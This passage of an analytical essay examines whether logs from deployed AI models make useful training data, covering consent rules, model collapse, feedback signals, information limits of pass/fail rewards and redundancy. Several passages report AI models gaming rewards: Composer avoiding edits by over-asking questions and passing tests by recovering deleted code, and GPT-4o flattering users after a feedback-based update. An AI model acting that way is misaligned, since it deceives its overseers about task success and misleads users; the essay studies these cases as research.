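Feedback is an exception to many of these limits. If a business user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic may train on the whole conversation. If a Gemini user who has turned Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google can use up to the last 24 hours of that person's chats.

Excluding business customers removes a large part of the token totals, including much of the API traffic. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) let Google use unpaid requests, but not paid ones, to improve its products, and applied the paid rules to everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. If most API traffic is paid, as seems likely, very little of it can enter a training set without the customer's consent.

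Companies do try to get that consent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, some API customers receive up to a million free tokens a day on larger models, and up to 10 million on smaller ones, for sharing their traffic. A million tokens would otherwise cost at most $30 at GPT-5.5's prices, so the logs evidently have some value. The offer excludes Enterprise customers and anyone with zero data retention. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a way for organizations to share their Claude Code sessions.

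Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer, so it has nothing to train on even if the customer later agrees. Anthropic's *API and data retention* normally rules out such contracts for four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, and requires 30 days of storage instead. Anthropic still promises not to train on this data without the customer's express consent. Its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives 30 days as the normal limit for API records. A company that trains a new model every few months would delete most such records before it could use them.

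The records that can be used by default come mostly from personal accounts, and include household questions, private writing, and code by hobbyists and freelancers. The contracts a law firm drafts, the code in a bank's systems, and the conversations of a customer-service agent built on an API are mostly missing. Some work is still included, because some people use personal accounts for their jobs.

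An AI company doesn't need a customer's permission to use its own staff's sessions. Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents could therefore supply many records of AI research and engineering, even if the company has few from law or medicine.

### Text the model wrote itself

A record that can be used may still contain little that the model doesn't already know. The model writes about half of all new tokens in both earlier estimates for Google. In the checkout session, anything the model explained about sales tax came from its own weights, so training on that explanation would teach it little. The new information was the programmer's rule that the discount comes off before tax, and the test failures from running the code.

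Training on model-written text can also make a model worse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse", which happens when each model in a series trains on the output of the one before. The models gradually get worse, losing rare material first.

Sampling explains much of this. Suppose one in 1,000 customer questions mentions a gift card, and the next model trains on 1,000 questions that the current model wrote. The chance that none of them mentions a gift card is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 37%. If none does and the next model therefore never writes about gift cards, every later training set will lack them too.

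A little real data prevents the loss from becoming permanent. If each round also includes 100 new questions from real users, the chance that at least one mentions a gift card is 9.5%, so the topic returns after about ten rounds on average. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, found that models avoided collapse when each generation kept the original data and added model-written data to it. Companies with users receive new requests every day, so they have little reason to train on a model's output alone.

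A more realistic danger is that a model trains on its own failures as if they were successes. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this with small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models attempted 30 tasks a day, such as buying a suitable item in a simulated shop, and each night trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. When a model judged its own attempts, it improved at first and then got worse.

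Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, runs with a larger share of failures in their training examples generally ended with worse results (rank correlation −0.81). The effect could be weaker or stronger for commercial models, because they are far larger and deal with real users.

Model-written text is more useful when something outside the model selects it. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating data, because an automatic check selects the correct attempts for training. The model produces the attempts, but the check adds information about which ones to repeat.

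One model's output can also teach a different model. Patel cites Epoch AI's finding that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. He thinks they catch up quickly because their developers can collect a leading model's answers through its public API. A company that trains a model on its own fleet's logs gets less of this benefit, because its own earlier model wrote the answers in them.

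### What filtering removes

Even chats between real people and a model contain a lot of material that is hard to learn from. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, examined WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o sort the users' messages into five types:

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
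| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at a request, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, with nothing added | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

In more than two-thirds of the messages, the user only asks for something. Messages with feedback are also short, averaging 272 characters compared with 725 for first requests. If all the other messages are as long as first requests, feedback makes up about 12% of what users type. If the same share applied to the 4 to 36 trillion tokens that people may write to Gemini each month, about 0.5 to 4 trillion would be feedback. That is still 2,400 to 22,000 upbringings' worth, before removing text that is of poor quality or can't be used without permission.

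Jin and colleagues then removed requests related to the image generator Midjourney from the collection and kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback. They also discarded all of ChatGPT's answers, because they were training a Llama model and didn't want it to learn from GPT's output. Llama wrote new answers to the same requests, then revised them according to the users' feedback. The researchers dropped any revision that a scoring model rated below the original.

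After this training, the model followed instructions and adapted to individual users better than the alternatives Jin and colleagues tested. They call quality filtering "essential" for using such noisy data. Their method also raised average accuracy on reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but that result came from simulated users who pointed out errors in math solutions. No public collection had real conversations of that kind, so the result is weak evidence that ordinary logs would improve reasoning.

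Filters can also be too strict. In Kongsilp's experiment, one judge let through few failures but also accepted few attempts overall. For two weeks, it kept four of five runs close to the results of a judge that knew the true outcomes. By day 60, the shortage of accepted attempts had brought the models down to the level of those that judged themselves.

A hypothetical example shows how permission and filtering combine. Suppose 30% of the sessions in some line of work take place on consumer accounts and 60% of those users allow training. Suppose also that 70% of their conversations pass the filters, about the share that Kleine Buening and colleagues kept. The usable part is then

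0.30 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 12.6%

In the earlier example of 10,000 copies and a *k* of 1,000, the fleet matched a person when 2.4% of its hours were usable. It could therefore lose another four-fifths of these records to missing feedback and redundancy and still keep up. But if only 3% of the sessions were on consumer accounts, as might be the case for securities filings, 1.3% would pass, and the fleet would be slower than the person even before those losses.

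### What companies still buy

AI companies also pay experts to produce training data. Patel points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies in this business, for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research, and people to turn old documents into polished Word files. The industry's products also include practice environments for reinforcement learning. Patel puts its revenue at billions of dollars a year and expects it to reach tens of billions soon.

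These purchases could mean that deployment logs are a poor substitute for expert data. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes finds a correct solution, which is why Patel thinks it needs so many expert examples first. If a model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, so training usually has nothing to reinforce. If expert examples raise the success rate to 1%, the same 1,000 attempts contain about ten successes. Deployment logs likewise contain few correct solutions to tasks the model almost always fails, unless users supply them.

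Practice environments also allow the repeated attempts that reinforcement learning needs. The programmer's checkout session happened once, and a log of it may not include the files and software needed to run it again.

However, the purchases don't prove that logs are poor. Much legal and financial work takes place on business accounts, which AI companies can't train on by default. They may be paying lawyers to write filings because they aren't allowed to use the ones lawyers already write with their models.

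Another explanation is that companies use logs and purchased data for different purposes. Expert examples can teach a skill the model lacks, while logs show what people ask for and where the model goes wrong. Jin and colleagues found that requests in WildChat were more varied than those in two widely used annotated datasets. The average difference between requests was 0.865 in WildChat, compared with 0.848 and 0.751 in the other two. The advantage over the more varied dataset is small, but they also point out that getting more annotated data requires a bigger budget for annotators, while more conversations accumulate as people use the model. Cursor used both purpose-built practice and user sessions to train Composer.

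This explanation fits the companies' behavior better, since OpenAI offers free tokens in exchange for logs while the industry continues to pay experts. But it also implies a limit on pooling, because deploying more copies doesn't add practice in skills that require expert examples and purpose-built tasks. The amount of that practice depends on what the company is willing to buy.

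## What the records say about success

A record that a company is free to train on may not show whether the model did the job. That depends on feedback signals, meaning anything in or after an episode that shows whether the attempt succeeded. The checkout session contains two kinds: the test results and the programmer's reaction to each edit. If someone asks a chatbot for a recipe and closes the window, the record contains neither.

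### Kinds of feedback

The table lists five kinds of signal, starting with those that are easiest to interpret.

| Signal | In the checkout session | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | The tests pass | It covers only what someone wrote a test for |
| Explicit rating | The programmer clicks thumbs-up | She has to bother to click, and may reward a pleasant answer |
| Accepted or rejected edit | She accepts the new function | She may not have read it closely |
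| Next message | She types that the discount comes off before tax | Many messages are vague, polite or about something else |
| Later outcome | Customers pay the right amount all month | It arrives late, often outside the log, and has many causes |

Even automatic checks can be wrong about quality. SWE-bench tests models on fixing real bugs in open-source software. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept.

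Users' messages are harder to interpret, but long conversations contain many of them. After the fifth turn, 83% of the user messages that Jin and colleagues examined asked for another attempt and gave some feedback. People who got a good answer early have probably left by then, so this feedback comes mostly from conversations that went badly.

Later outcomes are often the best measure of whether users got what they wanted. But if a badly worded contract ends up in court two years after a model drafted it, the session log won't include the court's decision. If a business drafted the contract through an API, the AI company will normally have deleted the log long before the decision.

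### Why pass or fail is worth at most one bit

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, learning whether it passed provides on average

***H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits**

| Chance of success | Information in the result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% or 10% | 0.47 bits |
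| 99% or 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 99.9% or 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

When a model almost always passes a task, the result is nearly certain in advance, so it provides little information. A pass or fail provides at most one bit, whether the task was a five-minute fix or a month-long project.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information models get from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the model can already partly predict it. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning that ends in a pass or fail provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent task that takes a million tokens provides at most a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that, for the same computing power, reinforcement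 learning on such tasks offers roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining.

A fleet avoids part of this cost because the model generates each attempt for a user who wanted the result anyway, whereas in a training run the company pays to generate every attempt. Each result still contains little information. If OpenAI's billion weekly users each made one request, and every request came with a clear pass or fail, each week's results would contain at most a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens provides 30 trillion bits at 3 bits each, which would take 577 years to collect from passes and failures at that rate.

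Ord himself warns against reading too much into such ratios. They give an upper limit on what a model could learn but don't measure what it does learn. A result on a useful task may also be worth more than the exact wording of a hasty website comment. A score for partial success can provide more than one bit, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became far better than people at particular games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for a program to learn another. Ord expects models trained this way to improve mainly at the skills their developers chose, with fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. If he is right, pass-or-fail results from a fleet should be most useful for skills that many copies practice in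 the same form, as with Cursor's Tab model, which learns the same thing from every request.

### How much more a message can teach

A written correction can contain much more than one bit. In Jin and colleagues' data, messages with feedback averaged 272 characters, or about 70 tokens. At Ord's 3 bits per token, that is roughly 200 bits, although many of them reflect the user's phrasing.

Knowing which step went wrong is useful on its own. If a 50-step session fails and every step is equally suspect, identifying the bad step provides log<sub>2</sub> 50, or about 5.6, bits of information. More importantly, the training program then doesn't have to compare many sessions to find the step that caused the failure.

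Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to use such information. Training attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, that one error among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model assigns a lower probability to the nonexistent tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Training then moves the probabilities the model assigns without the hint toward those it assigns with the hint, for that turn only.

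Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary conversations, using the user's next message as the hint. They calculate a score for each token of the model's original answer:

**score = log(probability after seeing the user's reply ÷ probability before)**

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES but adds a sentence, and the user complains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the complaint lowers the probability of the extra word "water" from 0.60 to 0.03 and raises that of "YES" from 0.50 to 0.90. The scores are −3.0 and +0.6, so training discourages the extra sentence and reinforces the answer. One message can therefore provide a separate score for every token. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing.

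Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used the 14,000 conversations mentioned earlier, which others had filtered for signs of feedback, and, separately, 14,000 they drew at random.

| Test | Before training | After feedback-rich chats | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
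| ArenaHard-v2, math and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and on random chats they mostly disappear outside the first two tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on math and coding. When Kleine Buening and colleagues instead trained it to imitate the answers in the logs, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the useful part of the logs was evidently the users' reactions. Some of the answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

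Learning one user's preferences took much less data. A simulated user wanted short, casual summaries for beginners. A judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original over 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and over 95% after 200. When the user's preferences reversed, Qwen3-4B adapted again. But the simulated user and the judge were the same model, so the feedback was more consistent with the test than a real person's would be.

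Jin and colleagues ran a comparison that separates the value of feedback from the rest of their method. Training normally taught the model to prefer its revised answers to the originals. In a control version, the model wrote new answers to the same requests without seeing the users' complaints. Another model then judged how often each version's answers beat the original ChatGPT ones:

| Version of the model | Wins against ChatGPT's original answers |
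|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on new answers written without feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on revisions guided by feedback | 52.0% |

About 70% of the improvement came without the complaints, from real requests, a scoring model to select good answers and training on pairs of answers. On AlpacaEval, a general test, the model scored 20.9% before training, 34.7% after training without the complaints and 35.2% after training with them. The complaints helped more with users' own conversations than on this test. Ten people also compared answers, and preferred the feedback-trained model's to the original's 72.6% of the time.

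These experiments support the claim that written feedback contains more than one bit per episode. They also show that, with today's methods, learning from more of those bits improves a model only a little.

### Edits that programmers keep or reject

Cursor has tested feedback on a much larger scale. After training on users' reactions, its Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, as it appears to be, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of typing (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement came from showing them fewer poor ones. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather fresh data, according to ZenML, a software company that collects case studies.

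Besides the deliberate invalid tool calls described earlier, the coding agent Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

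Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more common with real users, because the model can exploit more parts of the system, but also harder to get away with. Cheating in a simulation just earns the model a higher score, whereas real users object because they need working code. They describe each attempted trick as a kind of bug report. This check works as long as users can tell that something is wrong and the company measures more than the reward. For the clarifying questions, Cursor had a separate count of edits to check.

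Most Composer users still react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between messages, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since users would judge a finished result. Clearer judgments would reduce scoring mistakes, but each judgment alone would still provide at most one bit of information.

### When users approve of failures

Kongsilp's experiments with small models that trained every night also tested how well users' reactions indicate success. The first compared four ways of choosing which shopping attempts a model learned from, plus no training. A score of 100 would mean the model always bought exactly what the customer wanted.

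| Which attempts the model learned from | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| Those that truly succeeded | 63.2 |
| Those the user clearly approved of | 41.6 |
| Those the model judged successful | 27.0 |
| Those the model judged successful after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| None | 14.2 |

The users in this experiment reacted plainly. When Kongsilp made them react more like people, some responded to a failed attempt by warmly thanking the assistant for trying and leaving. A separate model that read only the reactions wrongly classified some of these thanks as approval. In three of five runs, the shopping model learned from one, two or three of these misclassified failures on the first night. By the next day it had stopped buying anything, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

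An improved reader, the overly strict judge described earlier, first checked whether the user had given a verdict at all. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognized only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. Models that learned from its judgments got about two examples a day, compared with 20 or 21 for models that learned from true outcomes. Kongsilp didn't test whether this shortage caused the first group's later decline.

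Large training batches average out only the errors that vary randomly from user to user, so a single thank-you misread as a sign of success would not make a fleet of deployed models collapse. But if most users thank the model after the same kind of failure, the data will count that failure as a success no matter how many records are collected.

Kongsilp found errors of this kind in τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. The user can't see the company's database, so she doesn't know whether the agent changed her booking. Before training, users approved of 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of successful ones. Training a model on more data of this kind would only reinforce the wrong behavior.

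For retail tasks, approval followed 50% of successes and 6% of failures, which looks like a good signal. Whether it is good enough depends on how often the model succeeds. If that chance is *s*, the share of approved attempts that really succeeded is 0.5*s*/(0.5*s* + 0.06(1 − *s*)):

| Chance of success | Approved attempts that really succeeded |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 80% | 97% |

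Approval is therefore least reliable for tasks the model usually fails, which are the ones it most needs to learn. Kongsilp's models started with low success rates, and 80% of the conversations they learned from were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate across all test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Models that learned only from real successes also got worse, falling from 23% to 13%. Nearly three-quarters of their examples came from airline tasks, and their success rate on telecom tasks, which they never practiced, fell from 32% to 10%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where models that learned only from real successes succeeded 35% of the time and the others 2%.

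The models were very small and the users were simulated, and in the shop the models learned little besides how to complete a purchase. OpenAI had a related problem with a model that hundreds of millions of people used. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users noticed that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

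That May, OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery, and it noted that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery.

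OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the clicks. But it limits Jackson and colleagues' argument that real users catch cheating. Users usually find out that code is broken when it fails to run, but someone praised for a bad business plan may click thumbs-up and discover the problem months later.

### Whether practice needs the real world

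Reed argues that real feedback on most work exists only where people use models for that work. His essay disputes the idea that AI systems shut inside a data center could improve themselves until they were better than people at everything. He thinks models become good at what they practice, and that AI companies have no records of people doing most kinds of work. Software is an exception, because the code is the product of the work. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice, and training on those is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

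Reed thinks better sample efficiency wouldn't solve this, because even a model that needs a thousand times less data can't learn from data that doesn't exist. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has records showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

Reed also gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. First, a system that has never done a job has no way to check whether simulated practice is making it better at the job or only at the simulation. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product before it goes on sale, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. Reed takes this second argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek and says he isn't sure he fully understands it.

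If Reed is right, the experience of a deployed fleet is more valuable than its small training gains so far suggest, because nothing else can replace it. But the company has to win customers in each line of work, persuade them to share their records and wait for results. Reed therefore expects progress outside coding to depend on deployment as well as research.

The evidence from coding supports simulation, at least for the part of the job done on a computer. Jackson and colleagues say that training in simulated coding environments has worked very well, but that the person giving instructions is much harder to simulate than the machine. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a real program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. The gains described earlier from training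 Composer on real users' reactions were small by comparison, but they came on top of simulated practice, so they don't show what either method could achieve alone.

Simulated practice also had the weakness Reed describes. Composer 2.5 sometimes passed the tests by recovering the deleted code from leftover files, without practicing the skill of rebuilding it. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect a fake environment, so the copy of a user's computer has to match the real one very closely.

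There is less evidence outside coding. In the personalization experiment with Qwen3-4B, simulated conversations taught the model to satisfy a preference that researchers had chosen in advance, so the experiment couldn't have revealed an unexpected one. The customer-service experiments point to an advantage of simulation that Reed doesn't consider. A simulated airline contains its own booking database, so the training program can detect that the agent cancelled the wrong flight even if the customer thanked it. A real airline could run the same check, but the result would be in the airline's systems, not the AI company's logs.

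Reed acknowledges some alternatives to deployment. An AI company can be its own customer for software and for some marketing, communications and legal work, or it could build factories and record the people it hires. One reader of his essay replied that companies might first deploy models in a few easy industries and that the skills learned there could carry over to others. Reed doubts this because he has seen no convincing evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes so broadly, while Amodei is betting that it will.

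His argument is strongest for work whose success depends on how other people respond, such as negotiating a deal or launching a product. When a computer can check the result, a company can do most of the practice in simulation and use real sessions to find where the simulation is wrong. This takes far fewer real sessions than learning the whole skill from them, but someone still has to record how those sessions turned out.

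## Redundancy: what each additional copy adds

A record can pass every test of permission, quality and feedback and still add nothing if other copies have already produced thousands like it. Patel expects this to limit what companies can learn from deployment. He imagines AI agents working as consultants and learning on the job. The first thousand would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

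One reader of his essay agreed about consulting but thought that many other jobs have a longer tail of rare situations. In AI research, the reader expects even the billionth copy to come across important things that no other copy has seen. They disagree about how often a job produces really new situations. Neither offers data, though a simple calculation can support either view.

### Rare situations

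Suppose a situation comes up once in every million tasks. Someone who completes 100,000 tasks in a career, the figure used earlier, meets it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 9.5%

If a situation comes up once in a million tasks, and a person does about 100,000 tasks in a career, about nine in ten people in that job would retire without seeing it. A fleet that does 100 million tasks a day would encounter it about 100 times each day.

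| How often the situation comes up | A person's chance of meeting it in a career | How often the fleet meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 tasks | Nearly certain | 10,000 times a day |
| Once in 100,000 tasks | 63% | 1,000 times a day |
| Once in 1 million tasks | 9.5% | 100 times a day |
| Once in 100 million tasks | 0.1% | Once a day |
| Once in 1 billion tasks | 0.01% | Once in ten days |

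Rare situations can matter a lot when there are many of them. If a job has 1,000 situations that each come up once in a million tasks, together they make up 0.1% of the work, so a model that failed on all of them but handled everything else perfectly would still fail one task in 1,000. A person would meet about 95 of them in a career, while the fleet would meet practically all of them every day.

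The calculation overstates the fleet's advantage in a few ways. The 100 million tasks cover every kind of work. If only one in 1,000 involves a lease, a problem that affects one lease in a million turns up once in ten days. Slow learning adds to the wait. At a *k* of 1,000, collecting enough examples takes 10 days if the situation arises 100 times a day, but 27 years if it arises once in ten days. Someone also has to notice that the model made a mistake. And people learn about rare cases from colleagues and manuals as well as from their own work.

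### When new situations become scarce

In many records of human activity, new items appear less and less often as the record gets longer. According to Heaps' law, the number of distinct items grows in proportion to *n*<sup>β</sup>, where *n* is the length of the record and β is less than 1. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, found this pattern in the words of texts, the songs people played online, the Wikipedia pages they edited and the tags they attached to things such as photographs.

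Suppose the number of distinct situations in a fleet's work follows the same law with β = 0.5, so it grows as the square root of the number of tasks. A hundredfold increase in tasks then yields only a tenfold increase in situations. The share of tasks that involve a new situation falls to a tenth of what it was, so the usable share *u* would shrink as the fleet grew.

The next table applies the law to Patel's consultants and compares how many new situations different groups of agents would add, assuming each agent does the same number of tasks.

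| β | Second thousand agents, relative to the first thousand | Last thousand of a million, relative to the first thousand | All million together, relative to the first thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.6% | 32 times |
| 0.8 | 74% | 20% | 251 times |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1,000 times |

Patel's intuition about consulting fits the first row, though any value of β for a real job is a guess. At β = 0.8, returns still diminish, but the last thousand agents are worth a fifth as much as the first thousand, which could easily justify collecting their records.

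Tria and colleagues also built a model that shows when new things don't become scarce. In the model, someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn of colored balls and returns it with ρ more of the same color, which makes familiar colors more likely. If the color has never come up before, they also add ν + 1 balls in colors not yet in the urn, because one discovery opens the way to others. When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of distinct colors drawn grows as *n*<sup>ν/ρ</sup>. With ρ = 4 and ν = 2, for example, β is 0.5. When ν is larger than ρ, the number of colors grows in proportion to *n*, as in the last row of the table.

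In the model's terms, the reader thinks ν is larger than ρ for AI research, because each result raises several new questions. For routine bookkeeping, ν is probably smaller than ρ. Tria and colleagues didn't test the model on jobs, so it clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

Repeats are also less wasteful for a slow learner than for a fast one. If a model needs 1,000 examples of a situation, the 500th is still useful. A situation that comes up at least once in 100,000 tasks will occur about 1,000 times or more in 100 million tasks, and a person is likely to meet it in a career of 100,000 tasks. If all the tasks belonged to one job and every record were usable, the fleet would therefore cover about a career's worth of situations in its first day, even at a *k* of 1,000.

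After 100 days, the fleet would have done 100 times as many tasks as after one day but, at β = 0.5, covered only ten times as many situations. A person's career is repetitive too, so this redundancy does little to stop a fleet from catching up with an experienced worker and mainly limits how far the fleet can go beyond that.

### How often requests repeat

Some of the best measurements of repetition come from research on semantic caches. A semantic cache stores a model's answers and reuses one when a new request means nearly the same as an old one, so the model doesn't have to run again. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) cites studies in which about 33% of web searches, and about the same share of requests in chat logs, were repeated or similar in meaning.

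The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives the share of requests that a cache could answer in one commercial system:

| Type of request | Share of traffic | Answered from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 35% | 55% |
| Documentation for programmers | 25% | 45% |
| Conversation | 15% | 12% |
| Financial data | 10% | 8% |
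| Legal questions | 8% | 10% |
| Medical questions | 4% | 6% |
| Other specialized fields | 3% | 7% |

The average weighted by traffic is 34%, close to the other estimate. Repetition is highest in programming, where AI companies already have plenty of records, and low in law, medicine and finance, where business contracts keep many records out of training. The hardest records to obtain may therefore be among the least redundant. The percentages depend on how similar two requests must be to count as the same and how long the cache keeps answers.

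Popular requests account for most of the repetition. Of the search queries examined in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), 30% had no equivalent anywhere else in the data. Among queries that appeared in 20 or more versions, a cache could have reused an earlier answer 96% of the time.

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* measured whether new requests become scarce over time. Arena runs a website where people compare two models' answers, and it studied 355,575 of these comparisons from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any prompt from an earlier day. Many of the duplicates were greetings, favorite test questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry", or prompts one person had submitted several times.

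The share of new prompts stopped falling and settled at 70–80%. If it stayed there, the number of new prompts would grow in proportion to the total (β = 1). However, a fleet doing 100 million tasks a day would handle 355,575 tasks in about five minutes, and new prompts could still become scarce in a collection thousands of times larger. Arena's visitors are also testing models, so they may ask stranger questions than people at work.

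Counting kinds of task instead of individual prompts gives almost the opposite result. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into work tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. In data from late 2025, Claude.ai conversations covered over 3,000 different tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. In a million conversations, those ten would appear an average of 24,000 times each, and the others an average of about 250 times each.

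By February 2026, the top ten tasks' share had fallen to 19% on Claude.ai but had risen from 28% the previous August to 33% in API traffic (Anthropic, 2026). Almost every task in the February sample had already appeared in an earlier one, partly because the tasks come from a fixed list that must eventually run out of new entries.

The drop in concentration on Claude.ai came partly from coding work moving to the API and partly from more personal questions about topics such as sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. A larger user base made the tasks more varied, but a model could learn little about skilled work from some of the added questions because they were simple.

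Even research, which should include many uncommon tasks, looks concentrated when counted this way. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the 207,049 sessions that Anthropic examined and linked to research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). But "data analysis" could cover both a clinical trial and a telescope survey, which may have little in common beyond the software.

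The share of a fleet's records that are new could be three-quarters or almost none, depending on how well the model generalizes. If reviewing one lease teaches a model to review any lease, the ten-thousandth lease is redundant even if its text is unique, but it may still be valuable to a model that has to learn each unusual clause separately. Poor generalization therefore makes records less redundant, but it also raises *k*, because the model needs more of them. An estimate that combines a very high *k* with very redundant records may be too pessimistic, because the two tend not to occur together.

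### Removing duplicates from training data

Developers of language models have long removed repeated text before pretraining, and the results show that exact copies add little. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that near-duplicates made up 3.04% to 13.63% of the documents in three text collections and 0.39% in a fourth, taken from Wikipedia. One web collection contained a group of 250,933 nearly identical documents.

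*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes earlier work in which models trained on data without duplicates did as well or better with less computation. Repetition can also do harm by increasing memorization. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that the more often a passage appears in the training data, the more a model memorizes it, especially if the model is large. It adds that keeping near-duplicates can help when the repeated material is particularly valuable. For instance, a company training on its fleet's records might want to keep many versions of a request that matters to its customers.

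Literal repetition matters much less than the uncertainty about *k*. If a third of requests are repeats, the company needs 1.5 times as many records to get the same number of distinct ones. Even if nine in ten were repeats, it would need only ten times as many, while estimates of *k* differ by factors of hundreds or more. But deduplication programs mainly look for similar wording, so they won't find two differently worded sessions that teach the same lesson.

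Identical requests can also lead to different experiences. Thousands of programmers may use almost the same words to ask an agent to fix their failing tests, but each request comes with different code. A training program should therefore check for duplicates by comparing whole episodes, including the files, the test results and the programmer's corrections.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

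The variety of a fleet's experience also depends on what the copies do. Two people debugging the same program may look for the fault in different places, but copies with the same weights tend to start in the same place. Their logs therefore contain many records of one approach and few of the alternatives.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how varied a model's answers are when there is no single right one. Each of 25 models answered 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, 50 times each. The study scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but one model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, averaging 0.71 to 0.82.

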